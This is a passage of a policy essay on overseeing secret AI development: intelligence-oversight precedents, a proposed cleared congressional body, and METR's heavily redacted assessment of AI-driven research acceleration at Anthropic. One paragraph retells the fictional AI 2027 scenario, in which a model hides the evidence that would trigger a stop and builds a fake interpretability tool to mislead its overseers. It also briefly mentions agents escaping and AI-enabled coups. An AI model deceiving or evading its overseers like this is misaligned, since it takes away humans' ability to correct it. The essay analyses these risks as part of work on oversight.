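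A second team of inspectors could check the first team's findings, because the developer couldn't refuse to let the second team in. The public would gain less. EU rules, for example, bar the Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains during formal proceedings.

Employees may tell an invited researcher things they wouldn't tell an official who can fine their company. Voluntary assessments would therefore still be useful alongside an inspection right, especially if employees could speak to evaluators without fear of losing their jobs.

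## Could a security-cleared body oversee secret AI development?

A security-cleared oversight body for AI would examine models that a developer or government keeps secret and judge them on the public's behalf. Many democracies oversee intelligence agencies this way, letting a small group of trusted people see the secrets because the agencies can't work in the open. Secret AI development poses a similar problem, since an inspector who finds something alarming in a company's records may have no right to tell the public.

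### How the United States and Britain oversee their spies

Before 1975, congressional oversight of the intelligence agencies mostly meant informal talks between agency heads and a few senior members, some of whom preferred not to know too much. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and the next month the Senate responded by setting up a committee under Frank Church to investigate. The Church Committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and opened Americans' mail, and that the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King.

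The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on requests to spy on people inside the United States. Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, after the Reagan administration had hidden its arms sales to Iran from the committees. The inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks led to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee dates from 1994.

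| Body | Who may see secrets | How it gets information | What it can stop | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Members, because of their office; staff need clearances | Agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed"; subpoenas | No operation directly, but Congress can cut off money | Unclassified reports; a chamber can vote to release secrets over the president's objection |
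| CIA inspector general | The inspector general and cleared staff | Agency records and employees; the director can block an inquiry but must tell the committees | Nothing; makes recommendations | Reports to the director and Congress; public versions need declassification |
| Surveillance court | Eleven federal judges, cleared staff and some cleared outside lawyers | Government applications and reports of violations | Surveillance that needs its approval | Important opinions, after a declassification review |
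| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Five members and cleared staff | Agency records and interviews | Nothing; makes recommendations | Public reports without classified details |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Nine parliamentarians bound by the Official Secrets Act, and vetted staff | Agencies must answer its requests unless a minister vetoes disclosure | Nothing; makes recommendations | Reports to Parliament, after the prime minister removes sensitive passages |

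Only the court can refuse permission in advance, and it never reviews most of what intelligence agencies do. The committees oversee much more of that work, but their members have other jobs. An inspector general is closest to an agency's daily work but reports to its director.

British law requires the British committee to say whether anything has been cut from a report, which is similar to the redaction statement that METR publishes voluntarily. A government can easily disable such a body. President Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it with too few members to issue a formal report.

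### Proposals for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, expects a developer to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keep it secret for months. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that the public typically learns of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. While the AGI stayed secret, a few dozen people would have to work out whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on.

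Kokotajlo doesn't think telling the president would solve this, because a president who already shared the secret might see a whistleblower as a traitor. He also points out that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing funding, while Stalin learned about it from his spies. Officials did brief a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, but most members voted for the spending without knowing what it was for. If Kokotajlo is right, a cleared body that answers only to the White House would be a weak check.

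His own proposal is much more open than oversight by a cleared committee. Developers would publish what their internal models can do, explain publicly why they think those models are safe, and let employees criticise the explanation. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into studying the models and the arguments for their safety, and no committee could match that. But he would still keep the weights from terrorists, and someone has to check the security measures that protect them. A cleared body is best suited to overseeing the material that stays secret.

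Forethought, a research organisation, has studied a related danger that it calls AI-enabled coups. A leader who controls very capable AI might no longer need the soldiers and officials whose refusal would normally stop a seizure of power. Oversight by people outside the leader's circle is one defence. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests adding new rules to the bills that Congress has to pass every year for the military and the intelligence agencies, which is easier than passing a separate law.

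*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board for a single national AGI project. The board would include technical experts, and Congress would give it legal authority to approve or reject key decisions, especially training new models or expanding a system's permissions. Development would stop at agreed risk thresholds, and either the technical staff or the leadership could call an emergency pause. No intelligence oversight body has a comparable veto over an agency's whole programme.

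An oversight board with a vote can still fail. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, describes one such failure at a company called OpenBrain. After an employee leaks a memo warning that the company's best internal model may be working against its makers, the government amends a contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. The model's successor learns what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading AI systems' thoughts, which works in every test and then falsely indicates that the model is harmless.

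In the other ending, the company brings in outside researchers, who help solve the technical problem. But the resulting superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is loyal to the committee. AI Futures Project describes this as giving a few company leaders and officials power over humanity's future. The story illustrates two design mistakes, though it is not evidence of what would happen. The committee's members helped run the project they were overseeing, and they answered to nobody outside it.

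In the same scenario, the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines or fires some staff sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they might blow the whistle. A vetting process that treats dissent as a security risk would remove the people an overseer most needs to hear from.

### What has Congress proposed?

Several senators have asked for a select committee on AI, like the ones that oversee intelligence. Ruben Gallego did so on 9 September 2026 and Ben Ray Luján on 24 September. According to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), Luján wanted a standing body that could build expertise, hold hearings and coordinate existing committees. He cited the summer's escapes by AI agents but didn't specify the committee's membership or detailed powers.

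After Democrats won the Senate in November, John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for majority leader to propose a select committee on AI. He asked for a committee with enough "power and resources" to keep up with AI, but didn't mention clearances or secret models (Hickenlooper, 2026). WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, supported the idea, while Ron Wyden wanted to see the specifics. The Republican Ted Cruz said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

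Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that House Democrats considered a select committee, and that earlier working groups and new committees had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) calls for one committee drawn from both chambers to address the danger of AI automating its own research. That danger arises mostly inside developers, so the committee would need access to models the public can't use.

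Broader plans also leave the choice of institutions undecided. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force developers to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. The next day, in *additional research for plan a*, the project said it was still very uncertain about the best strategy.

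### A possible design

A cleared US body could combine the wide access of the intelligence committees with a much larger technical staff. The rules below are one way to do this.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Membership | Twelve members of Congress, six from each party and six from each chamber, with no shares in AI companies |
| Technical staff | An office of 40 people, including 30 who can test models and read training code; a director with a single seven-year term; a two-year wait before staff can join a developer |
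| Access | All internal models, training records, agents' logs and monitoring systems; private interviews with any employee |
| Reporting duty | Developers tell the office about a new model within 7 days of first internal use, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and update their reports every quarter |
| Power to stop | The committee can ask the Commerce Secretary to pause a model's use; the secretary must do so or explain the refusal to the committee within 5 days, and the developer can appeal to a court |
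| Route to the public | A report every six months with a redaction statement; automatic release of older findings after 18 months unless the committee votes to keep them secret |
| Dissent | Any two members can publish a notice, without secret details, that an official or company has misled the public; the committee must then hold a recorded vote on releasing the evidence within 30 days |

The Commerce Secretary would have the power to pause a model, because a congressional committee can investigate a company but can't order it to switch a model off. Congress would have to pass a law to grant this power, as the FRONTIER Act would do for imminent catastrophic risks. If the secretary refused to order a pause, the committee could only publicise the refusal or persuade Congress to act.

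Under the seven-day rule, the office would have known about Claude Mythos Preview by 3 March 2026, five weeks before Anthropic announced it. If the office reviewed five developers each quarter, and each review took four specialists three weeks, the 20 reviews would take 240 person-weeks a year. Thirty specialists working 44 weeks each would provide 1,320 person-weeks, leaving most of their time for incidents, repeat tests and unexpected leads. At an average cost of $500,000 a person, the office would need $20 million a year, excluding computing costs. That is twice the budget of the US government's testing centre.

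### The telephone records

The NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk from 2001. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The surveillance court first approved the programme in 2006 and renewed its approval about every 90 days, and the intelligence committees also knew about it. The public learned of it in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders.

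The court had approved the program for more than two years based on the NSA's own account of how it used the records. In January 2009 the government admitted that the account was wrong. The NSA was automatically comparing new records with an alert list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935, about 11%, met the court's standard. The agency later said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

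Once the court learned of the problem, it generally required the NSA to get a judge's approval for each search, a restriction that lasted about six months. In 2011 the court also ruled that part of another NSA programme was unconstitutional because it swept up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and the agency changed its procedures. Both times, the court depended on the government to disclose the problem, and the overseers of an AI developer would often be in the same position. Technical staff who could read the code might have noticed the mismatch earlier, which is a strong argument for hiring engineers as well as lawyers, though the engineers would still need to look at the right system.

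Some members of the Senate committee did understand what was happening. Wyden and Mark Udall warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the law. They couldn't say what the interpretation was, and few people noticed. In March 2013 Wyden asked the director of national intelligence in public whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was false but did not reveal the programme.

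The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in its proceedings, but a senator who disclosed a secret could lose his committee seat and his colleagues' trust. The design's dissent rule would have let the two senators force a recorded vote. They might well have lost, because most of the committee supported the programme, but a vote on whether an official had misled the public would have been harder to ignore than a vague warning.

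The privacy board did its best work after the Snowden leak. It had no members from 2008 to 2012 and got its first full-time chair only a few weeks before the leak. By January 2014 it had published a long report on the bulk collection of phone records, with almost nothing withheld. The majority concluded that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Later that year it judged a different surveillance programme valuable and largely lawful, so it was not simply hostile to the agencies. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. A cleared body can evidently assess a secret programme fairly and explain it to the public, but the board began this review only after the programme had been leaked.

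### The Senate's study of CIA detention

After 2001 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used waterboarding and other brutal methods on some of them. In 2002 it briefed four leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees about its interrogation methods. The other members did not get a full briefing until September 2006, hours before President Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons. An agency that briefs only a few leaders can later claim that Congress knew, even though those leaders can't consult their staff or colleagues. The design's duty to report to the whole committee is meant to prevent this.

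The Senate committee began its study in 2009, after learning from the press that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff examined more than six million pages and wrote a report of about 6,700. They found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongfully, and had given Congress, the White House and the Justice Department inaccurate information about how well the interrogations worked. The CIA disputed the finding about effectiveness. Republicans, who had withdrawn from the study early, objected that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers. The lack of interviews was partly due to a parallel criminal investigation.

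The committee's investigators had to work in a CIA-controlled building, on a computer network the agency provided. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said the CIA had removed about 920 documents from the investigators' system in 2010 without telling them. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's side of the network. Inspectors who read an AI developer's records on its premises would also be working in a room the developer controls. They should at least run their own computers there, keep their own list of everything they receive, and store an encrypted copy of their notes elsewhere.

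After approving the study in December 2012, the committee spent two years negotiating the release of a summary of about 500 pages, and the full report is still secret. With a similar delay, a finding about an AI model would come out several generations too late, so the design releases older findings automatically. Automatic release is easier to justify for AI than for spying, because a human source may be in danger for decades after an operation, while a competitor would learn very little from the test scores of an 18-month-old model.

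Even so, the study succeeded where most other forms of scrutiny could not have, since no journalist could have read six million pages of CIA files. The summary gave the public a detailed account that the agency had fought to limit, and in 2015 Congress restricted all government interrogators to methods in the army's field manual. The CIA's inspector general had raised many of the same concerns in a secret 2004 review, which helped change the programme years before the public could read about it.

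### The British detainee inquiry

Britain's committee looked at mostly the same events twice. In 2007 it reported finding no evidence that British agencies were complicit in extraordinary rendition, the secret transfer of detainees. Its 2018 report, based on 40,000 original documents, identified 232 cases in which British personnel had continued to supply questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected that detainees were being mistreated. It also found cases in which they had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition by others. The main difference between the two inquiries was that the committee went through the agencies' records much more thoroughly the second time.

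Even in 2018, the committee could not complete its inquiry. The government refused to let it question officers who had been directly involved, so it decided to stop and publish what it had. Documents could show that an officer had sent a list of questions to an ally, but often not what the officer knew at the time. The committee acknowledged that this limited its conclusions. The government then rewrote its guidance for officers who deal with detainees held by other countries.

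An overseer of AI development that could read documents but not interview staff would have a similar gap. Logs may show that staff expanded a model's permissions in April, but only an interview would reveal that two engineers had objected. The design therefore includes a right to private interviews, which OpenAI's embedded assessors don't have. The law would have to protect employees who gave them.

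### Capture and small staffs

Overseers who work with the same people for years, and can discuss their work with almost nobody else, may come to share those people's outlook. Congress had this problem with atomic energy, another secret technology. From 1946, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had strong powers, including a right to be kept fully informed, and its members became experts. They also became leading promoters of nuclear power. Other members of Congress found it hard to challenge them, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Members of a joint committee on AI could likewise become promoters of the technology if they came to see their country's leading developer as a national champion.

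Term limits would reduce the risk, but members would have less expertise. Equal numbers from each party would prevent the majority party from shutting down an inquiry alone, but could also cause deadlock. A chair can also limit a committee's access to information. In November 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chair had excluded the committee from interviews with Nvidia's chief executive about chips reaching China. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, quote him as saying this might delay getting to the truth. Under the design, the technical office would keep its access whatever the chair wanted.

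Staff numbers matter more for overseeing AI than they did for the CIA study, because the evidence can grow faster than people can read it. The office would have to search the logs with AI, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. It should use another developer's model and have people check a random sample of what that model discards.

### What would reach the public?

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg (2026), who work on AI policy, say they want the Senate to avoid closed sessions altogether. In 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer held nine private "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives spoke to senators without the public or press present. The Senate released no comprehensive record. Hickok and Rotenberg argue that this secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because few people understood the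 proposals or why they were needed.

Those forums dealt with general policy, so there was little reason to close them. There is more reason to close a session on an unfixed flaw in a developer's monitoring. The committee could hold open hearings by default and close only the parts that would help an attacker or reveal a real trade secret.

A security-cleared body could privately recover much of the information that outsiders lose when a model is used only inside its developer. It would know what internal models can do, how quickly they are improving, and which incidents the developer or the body's staff have noticed. It could also examine training methods, permissions and monitoring. Like an inspector, it would learn little about ordinary use or attacks from outside. The public would mostly learn whether the overseers, whom it had some reason to trust, were worried.

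### Can the same rules bind private companies?

Congress sets intelligence agencies' budgets, and the president can dismiss their leaders. A congressional committee has much less leverage over a developer with billions of dollars in private revenue. The duty to keep the intelligence committees fully informed falls on government officials, so Congress would need a new law to place a similar duty on companies.

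A security clearance wouldn't by itself give the body access to a developer's files. The US government can classify information only if it owns, produces or controls it, so a company's internal model isn't classified merely because the company keeps it secret. A developer would more likely object that the information is a trade secret. The law would therefore have to give the body access to trade secrets, punish members or staff who leaked them, and fine developers that withheld them. Companies could still ask a court to strike down an unreasonable demand.

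Congress can already subpoena a company, and Democrats will control that power in both chambers from 3 January 2027. But lawmakers have to know what to ask for, and a company can contest a subpoena for months. A standing duty to report every new internal model would provide more oversight than occasional subpoenas.

Government contracts offer another route. American companies that do classified work must accept security inspections. If a foreign owner controls such a company, the government can require it to have government-approved directors who are US citizens with security clearances. Private companies can therefore work under cleared outsiders who have duties to the state. But they agree to this because they want the contracts, and a developer that disliked the terms could give up the work.

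Contracts also give the government and the developer a shared interest in secrecy. For about 30 years after the Second World War, three American telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. Nobody oversaw the companies as they would an agency, and Congress didn't know about the arrangement until the Church Committee investigated. If an intelligence agency used a developer's unreleased model today, a cleared body would need the agency's records as well as the developer's to see what the model was used for, because the developer's might show only that a government customer had used it.

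## Can confidential outside findings replace open scientific scrutiny?

A cleared committee would give the public a judgement but keep most of the evidence secret. METR has already published a similar judgement about a private company, which shows how much one is worth when readers can't see the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence behind them.

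### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI does much of the work of improving AI, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than anyone has prepared for. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Anthropic supplied free computing credits, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

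Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the information it received from Anthropic. Anthropic shared unreleased models' scores on internal benchmarks, the computing it used for training, and records of how efficient its training methods had become. METR also saw staff numbers, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. It interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

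METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing this with the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

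METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, roughly 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the causes add up and progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. METR was told that AI mostly assists human researchers and that fully autonomous contributions matter less so far.

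In informal Slack polls, staff using the strongest internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into them and because individual speedups can differ from the company's overall speedup.

According to Infobae, METR's acceleration figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but the internal scores make that argument hard to defend.

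METR also found that Anthropic had told the public less than it knew. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August risk report described AI as having sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), which nobody with only the public version could have discovered.

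### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's redaction statement, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the equivalent statement for its four-company pilot, METR had reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. The November report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

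Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing, that might slow progress. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding had changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Readers therefore have a tentative answer about whether the acceleration will continue, with little of the reasoning behind it.

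Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part. That may be right, but another expert could also reach a lower estimate from such ambiguous evidence.

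Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information. He said it might also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and he promised a report of the company's own analysis within weeks.

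The safety argument is serious. Most scientific results do no harm by spreading, whereas a method for speeding up AI research could help cause the danger METR was investigating. But the commercial argument supports many of the same cuts, so a reader can't tell which passages Anthropic would have removed for safety alone. KSL reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it another reason to care what investors read about its research.

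### Which claims can a reader check?

| Claim | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models have improved faster since October 2025 | Nearly all of it, by testing the models or comparing published benchmark scores | Very little |
| The index has risen 1.9 times as fast | The part that comes from released models | The scores of unreleased models and any benchmarks that only Anthropic holds |
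| Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration | The public wording and the private figures that METR disclosed | The rest of the private report |
| Growth in training computation wasn't the cause | Rough outside estimates from chips and spending | Anthropic's own records |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Whether the published reasoning is consistent | Most of the evidence |
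| No significant bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Almost nothing | METR's judgement of redacted evidence |

Even the partly checkable figure of 1.9 is less secure than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analytical choices, and 1.1 would barely count as an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An outsider with the full data could test both explanations.

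Public evidence can help show whether progress has sped up, but it helps much less in showing why. In an Epoch AI analysis, three of four measures of capability showed acceleration. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and for older models that don't. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. A new kind of model can therefore make an index rise faster whether or not AI is doing more of the research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at the public evidence soon after Mythos appeared and thought it was too early to tell. METR needed information from inside the company to attribute the acceleration to AI.

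### What open scrutiny does

In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science. Scientists should judge a claim by the same standards whoever makes it, share their findings as common property, put the search for truth above personal gain, and treat every claim with organised scepticism. He thought fraud was rare in science mainly because rivals check one another's results, not because scientists are unusually honest. By the same reasoning, someone can believe METR is completely honest and still want another group to check its work.

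Other people can also catch mistakes that honest researchers repeat however often they recheck their own work. The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that data support a conclusion only in combination with background assumptions. A group whose members all share an assumption may not realise they are making it. She thought a community becomes more objective by exposing its assumptions to criticism and changing its mind when the criticism is good. This requires public venues for criticism, a real response to critics, and shared standards for settling disputes. It also requires that people with high status can't simply ignore everyone else.

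METR and Anthropic met some of these conditions in private. Anthropic's staff often discussed the analysis with METR, and METR changed its mind about bottlenecks during the work. But Anthropic decided who could take part. If METR and Anthropic share a mistaken assumption about how research works, a critic from outside their circle is most likely to notice it, but that critic can't see the evidence.

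A case from economics shows why it matters that anyone can be a critic. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he found that a formula had left out five countries. After he and two colleagues corrected this and changed some disputed choices about data and weighting, the average was 2.2% growth. No editor had appointed Herndon to review the paper, and he found the formula error only after he had the original file.

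Outsiders can sometimes do useful work with a single published number. Anthropic disclosed that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied standard economic models to this figure. Under every model he tried, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming each line of code was as good as before. He noted that some colleagues disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

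Readers then examined his assumptions in public. One commenter on Kwa's post worked through the case where research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If each initially takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes coding *s* times faster, the time needed for the same research falls from 1 to 1/2 + 1/(2*s*). Even if coding became instantaneous, the output of research and useful code could only double. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that the proportions aren't so strictly fixed or that much of the extra code is of little use. The exchange didn't settle the question, but it identified the assumption the answer depends on. METR's redactions prevent readers from examining most of its evidence in the same way.

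Openness also lets researchers build on earlier results. To predict how Anthropic's progress will change, forecasters need to know why it sped up. If progress stays at twice the old rate, the next 12 months will bring two years' worth of the old progress. If AI's contribution feeds on itself and the rate climbs steadily from two to four times the old one, they will bring about 2.9 years' worth. METR's published average is consistent with both futures. The data on diminishing returns might help tell them apart, but outsiders can't study those data.

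Open science often falls short of this ideal. In 2015 a large group of psychologists published repeats of 100 studies from leading journals. Almost all of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Publication had given anyone the chance to repeat those studies, but few people had tried. Still, the psychologists discovered the scale of the problem because they could read and follow the original methods. If METR's main estimate is wrong because of something in the redacted pages, only METR and Anthropic could find out.

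### JASON's secret reviews

Scientists have reviewed secret work for decades. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government since 1960, often on classified military questions. Its members have security clearances and choose their own successors. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency ended its funding after JASON refused to admit people the agency had put forward. Another Pentagon office took over the contract, so JASON kept its independence, but it had nearly lost its work.

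In 2006 JASON reviewed classified research on how the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons age. Its short public summary concluded that most types would last at least a century, longer than planners had assumed. Officials and members of Congress could use that conclusion in debates about how soon the country needed to make new cores, but physicists without access to the classified research could not reproduce the estimate from the summary. In 2019 JASON warned that the government had since given research on ageing plutonium too little priority.

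Closed review worked reasonably well here for reasons that don't fully apply to METR's report. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories had done the research, and they could criticise each other because they were long-standing rivals with access to the same secrets. JASON, a separate group, then reviewed their work. At Anthropic, METR did the analysis, and no independent group with the same access has reviewed it. Anthropic's staff commented, but they worked for the company being assessed.

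Scientific journals also use confidential reviewers, but those reviewers help decide whether to publish an article that anyone can then criticize. In a confidential assessment of an AI developer, the reviewers are also expected to replace those later critics.

### Is a verdict enough to act on?

Decision-makers often need an answer more than they need the data. Suppose a government wants to finish a safety programme before Anthropic's models advance by what used to be two years' progress. At 1.3 times the old rate it has about 18 months, at twice the rate it has 12, and at three times it has 8. Officials can't see why METR chose those figures, but all three leave them less time than past trends would suggest, which is enough reason to start early.

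METR's finding is also more credible than a confidential reassurance would be. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence moved them away from their earlier view. METR also published the criticism of Anthropic's August report even though the company did not welcome it. Both facts support METR's credibility, though a company about to sell shares might not mind the public learning that its research is going quickly. The evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic is another reason for some caution.

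How much evidence people demand should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If officials act on METR's report by preparing early and the acceleration turns out to be 1.1, they have spent some money too soon. If officials instead relax because a secret review mistakenly found no acceleration, they could be unprepared for much more capable models. It is therefore reasonable to take precautions based on a trusted confidential finding, but to ask for more evidence before using one to permit a risky activity.

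Investors accept a verdict of this kind when they rely on audited accounts without reading the company's ledgers. Bad accounts tend to come to light eventually, though, because the company runs out of cash. Similarly, if Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, outsiders can measure whether they are as capable as METR was told. But no later event will show as clearly whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration or 40%.

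A verdict based on confidential evidence can't replace shared knowledge, even when it is right. Economists can't use METR's data to improve their models of research, and safety researchers at other institutions can't look for signs that METR missed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Someone who disagrees with her can argue about the wording of the threshold but not about most of the evidence, so the public debate depends on how much people trust METR.

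### Making secret evidence easier to check

Redaction statements are the easiest remedy, and METR's kept readers from seriously misunderstanding the published evidence as the whole case. The statement would be more useful if it gave METR's opinion on whether the redactions were justified, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025. METR has disclosed that its team disagreed about the acceleration, and it could also publish each member's estimate. Readers would learn far more about the disagreement from a list of numbers from 1.2 to 3 than from the word "most", and the list wouldn't reveal any of Anthropic's methods. Narrower redaction rights would help more than better descriptions of what is missing. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that a separate agreement from October allows only limited redactions, in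 areas such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

Evaluators can usually publish their methods even when they can't publish the data. METR could release the code that produced the figure of 1.9, with the scores of unreleased models removed. Other researchers could then run it on public models, vary the assumptions and see how much the result changes. Survey methods are even safer to disclose, because the wording of a staff survey is unlikely to help a competitor train a better model. When Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

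A reporting standard would make such details routine. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed one called STREAM in 2025, for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out what a developer's report on a model should disclose about each test, including these points:

- what danger the test is meant to measure, and how its results bear on that danger;
- how the testers built and scored it;
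- which version of the model they used, and how hard they tried to bring out its full ability;
- how people performed on the same tasks, where the testers made that comparison;
- how the results affected the developer's conclusions.

STREAM would need changes before it could cover a study like METR's, which combined an index, interviews, surveys and company records. An adapted version might require evaluators to list every analysis they tried, explain how they chose their interviewees, and state which conclusions depended on each piece of evidence. Much of METR's report might already meet such a standard. But readers can be unable to repeat a study even when its methods are described perfectly, so the standard would mainly help them notice weak methods and compare one report with the next.

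A second cleared team could examine the redacted evidence, which readers can't. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and everything else Anthropic knows, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Congress could then pass the material to reviewers whom neither METR nor Anthropic had chosen. How much they added would depend on the source of any mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that METR's conclusion has a 10% chance of being wrong, half of it from errors in METR's analysis and half from misleading data. A second team that reanalysed the same data and caught nine in ten of the analysis errors would reduce the total risk only to 5.5%. To reduce it further, the team would have to check the data against Anthropic's original records.

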